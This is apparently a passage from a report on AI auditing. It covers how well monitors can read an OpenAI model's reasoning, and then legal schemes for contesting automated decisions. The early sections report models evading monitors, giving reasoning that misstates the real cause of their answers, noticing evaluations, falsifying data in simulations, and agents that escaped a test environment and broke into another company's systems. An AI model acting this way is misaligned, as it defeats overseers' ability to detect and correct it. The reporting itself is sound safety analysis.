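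OpenAI measured the effect by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. A monitor scores high only if it both detects the behaviour and clears the cases where it is absent. The score is usually the product of these two rates, so a monitor that catches 90 per cent of real cases and clears 80 per cent of innocent ones gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0. Monitors that saw only the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the actions, generally scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the actions scored higher for Astra.

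Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. But in some tests the gap remained even when the reasoning was equally long. In one set of health questions, a deliberate change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on seemingly unrelated grounds. The improvement for actions is less encouraging than it sounds, because in one test Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done.

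OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires little written reasoning. Most of the findings on evasion come from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show that it can do this but not how often it would do so unprompted.

Astra's design also caused concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same layers and so allow more computation before each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought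 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes do help models reason without writing their reasoning down. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### How developers use the evidence

OpenAI released Astra despite this decline. The company argues in the system card that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions in alignment tests, and that this gave OpenAI enough confidence to deploy the model. In one such test, both models continued 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's use of its coding tool. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

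Astra might have behaved well because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning expressed that suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This filter removes only the suspicions that were written down. If Astra now leaves more out of its reasoning, the filter will miss more of them, so the behavioural evidence depends partly on how well the reasoning can be monitored, which has declined.

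Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, was more cautious. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

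OpenAI also uses internal evidence while its models are running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that its monitoring starts with probes on a model's activations. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and people respond to serious alerts. OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying an incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. A live incident in September is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the replayed attack looked like. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case shows how much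 the probes contribute, because other models also review the reasoning and actions.

Nobody has settled how much evidence of this kind is enough. Taylor and colleagues required their investigators to be at least 90 per cent confident about each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent suspicious of each harmless model. *AuditBench* counted one correct guess in ten as success. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond "a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the Astra card gives no number for that limit.

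The next release shows why a number would help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. This trend weakens OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use, because OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of them.

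Training might reverse some of the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, which reduces the danger that a model learns to fool one. But the reward alone doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, because reasoning can predict an answer well and still misstate why the model chose it.

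### Is reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that a doctor may be justified in relying on a system that has proved accurate, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have defended a similar view. Efforts to see inside a system assume instead that reliable behaviour is not enough.

Medicine offers good support for the idea that reliable results can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and some treatments with convincing explanations have failed in trials. A patient might reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain to a less accurate one with a clear explanation.

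The glass-box method relies on the same thought, since people who use it have to trust a record of behaviour. But the argument is weaker for the bank than for the doctor. A clinical trial can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient, but the bank can't check whether the people it refused would have repaid. Another difference is that the patient and her doctor want the same thing, whereas the bank may profit from refusing an applicant who deserves a loan.

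Reliability is also measured across many decisions, while a refused applicant wants to know whether her own refusal was correct. If a bank refuses 10,000 people and 95 per cent of those refusals are correct, 500 people have lost a loan they should have had. None of them can tell from the overall figure that they are among the 500. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* describes a decision as contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. That is a reason to give people explanations even if explanations don't improve accuracy.

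The glass-box method's norms can explain why the bank was free to refuse an applicant, but not why it did. The bank can tell her that her payments would take 33 per cent of her income and that it guarantees approval only below 30 per cent, but it may have approved someone else at 33 per cent. To give her the actual reason, it would need to know what made the difference in her case. For mortgages, the bank can follow Rudin and use a readable model, so it rarely has to choose between reliability and reasons. A hospital that diagnoses disease from scans may have to choose, and London's argument is more persuasive there.

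### Matching the evidence to the question

When the bank investigates its assistant's attempted payment, it needs different evidence for each thing it wants to know.

| Question | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did it break a rule? | The log of inputs, actions and approvals | The log may be incomplete, or the rule badly written |
| Why did it break the rule? | Repeated runs with one detail changed, changes to the activations, and written reasoning as a source of leads | The written reasoning may leave out the real cause |
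| Would it break the rule elsewhere? | Varied tests and monitoring, or the model itself if it is simple enough to read | The tests may miss the situation that matters |
| Does it pursue a hidden aim? | Varied prompts, further training and internal analysis together | Finding nothing is weak evidence |

Changing one detail at a time can explain much of why the assistant made the payment. If the assistant stops choosing the wrong account when someone removes a particular email from its inbox, the email probably caused the error, even if the assistant's written reasoning gives a different cause. The bank needs a copy of the assistant for this test but no access to its activations.

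A hidden aim is harder to investigate because the assistant may misbehave only when the aim gives it a reason to. If a probe suggests that the assistant favours one insurance company, the bank can ask it to recommend insurance to many invented customers and compare the results. This turns the suspicion into a requirement that anyone can check. If the probe finds nothing, the bank has learned much less. In *AuditBench*, every model had a hidden behaviour, but even with ten guesses and the best tool, the agent failed to identify it in 42 per cent of investigations.

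## How do audits and the law use outside checks and inside access?

When an applicant disputes a mortgage refusal, the evidence available to her depends on what the bank recorded at the time and on what the law lets her, a regulator or an auditor demand. Under most existing rules, people checking an AI system start with records and test results, and they see its internals late or not at all.

### Agreeing on the rules before the dispute

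In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella and colleagues adapt the glass-box method to a single disputed decision. They propose that every automated system whose decisions people can contest should come with a *compliance contract*, a formal specification of the rules it must follow. When someone contests a decision, a checker tests whether the system followed the contract in that case.

The organisation's developers and lawyers draft the contract together. They list the laws and standards that apply to the system and interpret them as concrete norms, written in a language that lets a program detect violations. They then discuss the draft with colleagues and, where possible, users and regulators. Aler Tubella and colleagues particularly want the regulator's approval, because the organisation could then answer a complaint about legality just by showing that the system obeyed the contract.

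That would make disputes quicker and more predictable, but it would favour the organisation. Suppose the bank's contract contains the 30 per cent norm, and an applicant thinks that ten years of paying her rent on time should count too. The check would show that the bank was free to refuse her, and her objection to the norm itself would have no effect. The drafters may not have consulted her about the norm either, since they consult users only where they can.

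To re-examine a decision, the checker needs the inputs and what Aler Tubella and colleagues call the "state of the world" at the time. For a mortgage, this state could include the central bank's interest rate, the lending policy in force and the decisions on similar applicants. If the system learns from new data, the checker also needs the version that made the decision, so a bank that retrains its model every month has to keep the earlier versions.

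Such thorough records can conflict with privacy. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that an organisation without a full record could rerun the decision under a monitor, which would still reveal some violations. But the bank can do this only if it keeps the applicant's data and the old model.

The same contract could govern checks on every decision, but Aler Tubella and colleagues think it may be cheaper to check only contested ones and accept the penalties for any violations. Mistakes that nobody contests would then go unexamined. If a bank wrongly refuses 500 people and only 20 complain, it will never re-examine the other 480 refusals. People who don't know their rights, or can't spare the time to complain, will probably be over-represented among the 480.

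### The Lufthansa fares

Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the contract with a real dispute. The German airline Air Berlin stopped flying in October 2017, leaving Lufthansa with a monopoly on some domestic routes for a few months. Fares rose, customers complained, and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, investigated. Lufthansa replied that it had not changed its pricing structure and that software set the fares automatically, according to The Daily Star's *Airlines can't blame computer models for higher fares*.

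Airlines usually divide similar seats into price tiers and sell the cheapest tier first. Aler Tubella and colleagues derive two norms from this practice:

- The airline must sell out a cheaper tier before it offers a more expensive one.
- Prices in a tier must stay within 30 per cent of the average for the same tier, route and day over the previous five years.

A program can check both norms against a sales record, but the norms leave a large gap. Suppose a plane has 150 seats in three tiers, priced at €80, €100 and €160.

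| Flight | Seats sold in each tier | Average fare | Obeys both norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bankruptcy, 50 seats in each tier | 50, 50 and 0 | €90 | Yes |
| After it, with the same tiers | 50, 50 and 50 | €113 | Yes |
| After it, with one seat in each cheaper tier | 1, 1 and 148 | €159 | Yes |

On the second flight, the average fare is 26 per cent higher because more people want to fly. On the third, it is 77 per cent higher because the airline has removed almost all the cheap seats. The norms treat both flights alike because they restrict each tier's price and the order of sale, but not the number of seats in a tier.

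The second norm has other problems. Read literally, it forbids a 40 per cent discount as well as a 40 per cent increase. It also forbids gradual increases, because a fare that rises by 10 per cent every year will always be about 32 per cent above its five-year average. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer the norms as a simple example, and an airline could repair them. But a regulator that had already approved the contract would have agreed to dismiss complaints about the third flight.

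The paper's account of why Lufthansa wasn't punished also differs from the regulator's. According to Aler Tubella and colleagues, Lufthansa showed that its cheaper tiers were almost sold out and that prices within each tier were comparable to those of earlier years. The Bundeskartellamt's *Lufthansa tickets 25-30 per cent more expensive after Air Berlin insolvency* (2018) doesn't mention tiers. The authority decided against formal proceedings because easyJet soon entered the market and fares fell again. It also took into account that losing Air Berlin's seats would have raised prices even with healthy competition.

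The investigation was a thorough outside check. The Bundeskartellamt randomly sampled 412 flights on the 13 busiest domestic routes and compared their fares with those of identical flights a year earlier, using data on 56,064 tickets. Fares had risen by 25 to 30 per cent on average, and by much more in some cases. The authority then collected fares for February 2018 to see what difference easyJet had made. In its view, it did not matter whether an algorithm or a person had caused the increases.

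So the regulator did not need to see inside the pricing system, but it could not have reached its conclusion from Lufthansa's inputs and outputs alone, because it also had to know how many seats had disappeared from the market and whether a competitor was coming. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best when rules concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world. By that standard, it suits mortgage norms about income and loan size better than norms against abusing a monopoly.

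### Why an explanation doesn't settle the dispute

An organisation might respond to a complaint about a decision by explaining how its system reached it. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that an explanation does not establish whether the system broke a rule. Someone still has to compare the explanation with the rules, and if it is vague or inaccurate, people can disagree about the result.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a loan refusal that took the applicant's age into account. Age helps explain the refusal, but the refusal could still be illegal discrimination. To justify it, the bank has to show that it followed an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to repay before they retire. Suppose people retire at 67 and two applicants, aged 35 and 45, each want a 30-year loan. The bank could truthfully tell both that their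 age counted against them, but the policy justifies refusing only the 45-year-old, who would still be paying at 75. The 35-year-old would finish at 65.

Dignum and colleagues, who include three of the four people behind the compliance contract, propose settling such disputes through a formal dialogue. The bank's representative begins by asserting that the refusal was right. The applicant denies it, so the representative must give a reason, and the applicant can attack either the reason or the facts behind it. For example, the representative might say that people over 18 can't have a youth loan. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can, and the representative points to an identity card showing that she is 26. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses, so the applicant wins if the bank can't justify its decision.

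This improves on the compliance contract because the applicant can argue that the bank chose the wrong norm or misapplied a counts-as rule by treating her adult children as dependants. The bank would still draw up the list of permitted arguments, though Dignum and colleagues suggest people could contest the list too. They present the dialogue as an early idea and have not tested it on real disputes.

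One permitted argument is that the bank approved someone with the same characteristics. The applicant will rarely know of such a person, because the bank holds the records and other customers have a right to privacy. European judges have faced the same difficulty.

### The right to contest a credit score

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

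The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A woman whom the court papers call OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

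In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Inputs and outputs can partly show whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a bank's log. If the bank refused 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the outcome, even if a loan officer signs every refusal. The auditor would have to check that those applicants didn't also have low incomes or some other feature that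 could explain the refusals.

The German law in the case also bars lenders from using a score calculated exclusively from address data, a rule that resembles a glass-box requirement. Anyone who can see the inputs can check this, but an agency can comply by adding a second input and giving it almost no weight. The law also requires the data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction, but this doesn't exclude proxies like the district in the earlier example.

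A later case dealt with what a person can find out about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score that showed very good credit. Its only explanation was that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

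In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the claimant was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A bank can produce that kind of explanation without looking inside its model. It can lower the applicant's requested loan by $20,000, run the system again and report whether she would have qualified. A regulator with permission to run trial cases can check the bank's claim in the same way. CK's case shows why such checks are needed, because the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

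The CJEU gives explanations a larger role than Aler Tubella and colleagues do, because a person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. The two positions are compatible, since the applicant may need an explanation to discover that the bank used her age, and then a norm to establish whether that was allowed.

The Austrian court's expert had also proposed that Dun & Bradstreet list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could compare them with hers. This would test a relational norm, but it would also give her information about other people. The CJEU ruled that a firm that wants to protect other people's data or trade secrets must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of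 access, as Austrian law generally did. In Europe, commercial secrecy can therefore limit who inspects a scoring system, but it does not entitle the owner to refuse all inspection.

### When European authorities can look inside

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in hiring, education and public services. These systems must automatically log events while they operate. The Act also requires post-market monitoring, which means that a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must collect and analyse data about its performance once customers are using it.

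A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

National regulators called market surveillance authorities will enforce the duties. The European Commission's *Article 74* explains that they can examine a provider's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code. Under the conditions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an authority seeking source code must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act. It must also have exhausted tests, audits and checks of the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

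This order resembles the glass-box approach, because the authority has to try outside checks before it asks for the code. It suits requirements such as the 30 per cent norm, where a test can reveal a violation directly. It works less well for a hidden fault that outside tests don't trigger, since the authority may have no reason to think its tests were insufficient.

Source code may not help much in any case. *Algorithms and Competition*, the Autorité de la concurrence's study of pricing software, distinguishes "descriptive" algorithms, whose strategy people can work out from the code or a description, from "black-box" algorithms, whose behaviour people can hardly interpret. The code for a bank's neural network mostly describes how to train and run it. The network's weights contain what it has learned, and the clause on source code doesn't mention them.

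The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate such a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through an API, which lets the experts' programs query the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

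The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the information it requested from the provider is insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks without meeting that condition, and the article doesn't reserve source code for a last resort in either case. The phrase "other technical means" might also cover access to weights and activations, depending on how the Commission and the courts interpret it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission adopted an implementing regulation for such evaluations the same year. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

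### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required an input-output audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

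impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a hiring tool selected 62 per cent of group A and 48 per cent of group B, like the realistic lender in the earlier comparison of fairness norms, the ratio for group B would be 48/62, or about 0.77. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires the measurement but sets no pass mark, which in glass-box terms would be the norm. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has therefore complied with it, though a rejected candidate could still sue under other discrimination laws.

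Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the shares are equal, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them.

Pooled data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Employers that share a tool can rely on one audit of it if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose the tool selects 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men at one employer, a ratio of 0.5. At the other employers in the pool, it selects 180 of 900 women and 180 of 900 men. The combined rates are 19 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

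Few employers have published the required information. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The CJEU faced a similar loophole in the SCHUFA case and closed it by looking at how lenders used the score in practice. A city inspector could do the same, but would need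 each employer's records.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors. An outside check needs much less access than inspecting a model's weights, but someone still has to hand over the log. Groves and colleagues also criticise the law's assumption that publishing bias figures will be enough to stop employers from using biased tools.

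### What access frontier developers have promised

No comparable formula exists for the most advanced language models, and much of the outside scrutiny depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

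People described as "embedded" evaluators or "auditors" can have very different levels of access. An embedded evaluator who can only chat with a finished model may learn little more than a customer would. One who can train the model further could run the kind of test that exposed a sandbagging model in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. An evaluator may also benefit from reading internal incident reports and from having more than the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

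An evaluator also needs to know whether a company's promise lets her publish unwelcome findings without its approval, and whether the company can end her access at will. Breaking a voluntary promise may damage a developer's reputation, but refusing a request under Article 92 can lead to a fine. The Commission can also choose its own experts, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose people it expects to be lenient.

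### Who writes the norms, runs the check and pays

These schemes distribute the work differently.

| Scheme | Who writes the norms | Who checks | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance contract | The organisation, ideally with its regulator's approval | Left open | Inputs, outputs, events and the state of the world |
| GDPR complaint about a score | EU and national legislators | A data protection authority or court | Personal data and, in a dispute, trade secrets |
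| AI Act rules on credit scoring | EU legislators, with detail from technical standards | The provider first, then a national authority | For the authority: documents, data and tests, then source code |
| New York hiring audit | The city | An auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | Selection or scoring data |
| EU evaluation of a general-purpose model | EU legislators | The Commission or its experts | The model, through an API or other means |

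An organisation that writes its own norms can fit them closely to its system, but it can also leave out any it would fail. If a city writes the norms instead, every employer has to use the same formula, which makes results comparable and stops employers from choosing a flattering definition. But a formula suited to one tool may hide bias in another, as the median does when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. None of these schemes guarantees that the people affected can take part. How far they should take part is the problem of stakeholders discussed earlier.

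The AI Act relies heavily on companies to check themselves. A provider of a credit-scoring system can assess it against the Act's requirements without an outside body before putting it on the market. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than an independent audit, and the provider knows the system best, but a national authority might not examine the system until something has gone wrong.

New York requires auditors to be independent. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't be an employee of the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who reports embarrassing ratios every year may lose the client, even if she follows the rules. A fixed formula limits how much she can favor the client, but she still has to decide which data to accept and how to handle missing records.

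In the Austrian case, by contrast, the court appointed the expert who worked out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. A regulator could similarly assign auditors to banks and collect the fees itself, so that no bank could reward a favourable report with another contract. This would remove one reason for leniency, though auditors could still lack competence or time.

Liability is clearest when a single company owns the system and makes the decision. In the Lufthansa investigation, the Bundeskartellamt insisted that a company remains responsible for its prices even when an algorithm sets them. It also found that airlines set the parameters separately for each flight and entered unexpected events by hand, so people had influenced the fares that Lufthansa attributed to its software.

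Responsibility is harder to assign when one firm develops a system, another audits it and a bank uses it. If the system wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank can point to the audit, the auditor can point to the data it received, and the developer can say that the bank chose the settings. New York's law lets the city fine an employer that uses an unaudited tool up to $1,500 for each violation, with each day of use counting as a separate violation, but it sets no equivalent penalty for careless auditors.

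A bank that buys a glass box from a vendor could therefore end up with a certificate that nobody takes responsibility for. This is the danger behind the comparison with private militias in *Governance by Glass-Box*. To prevent it, the contract or the law would have to specify who compensates the applicant if the system passes its audit but still breaks the norm.
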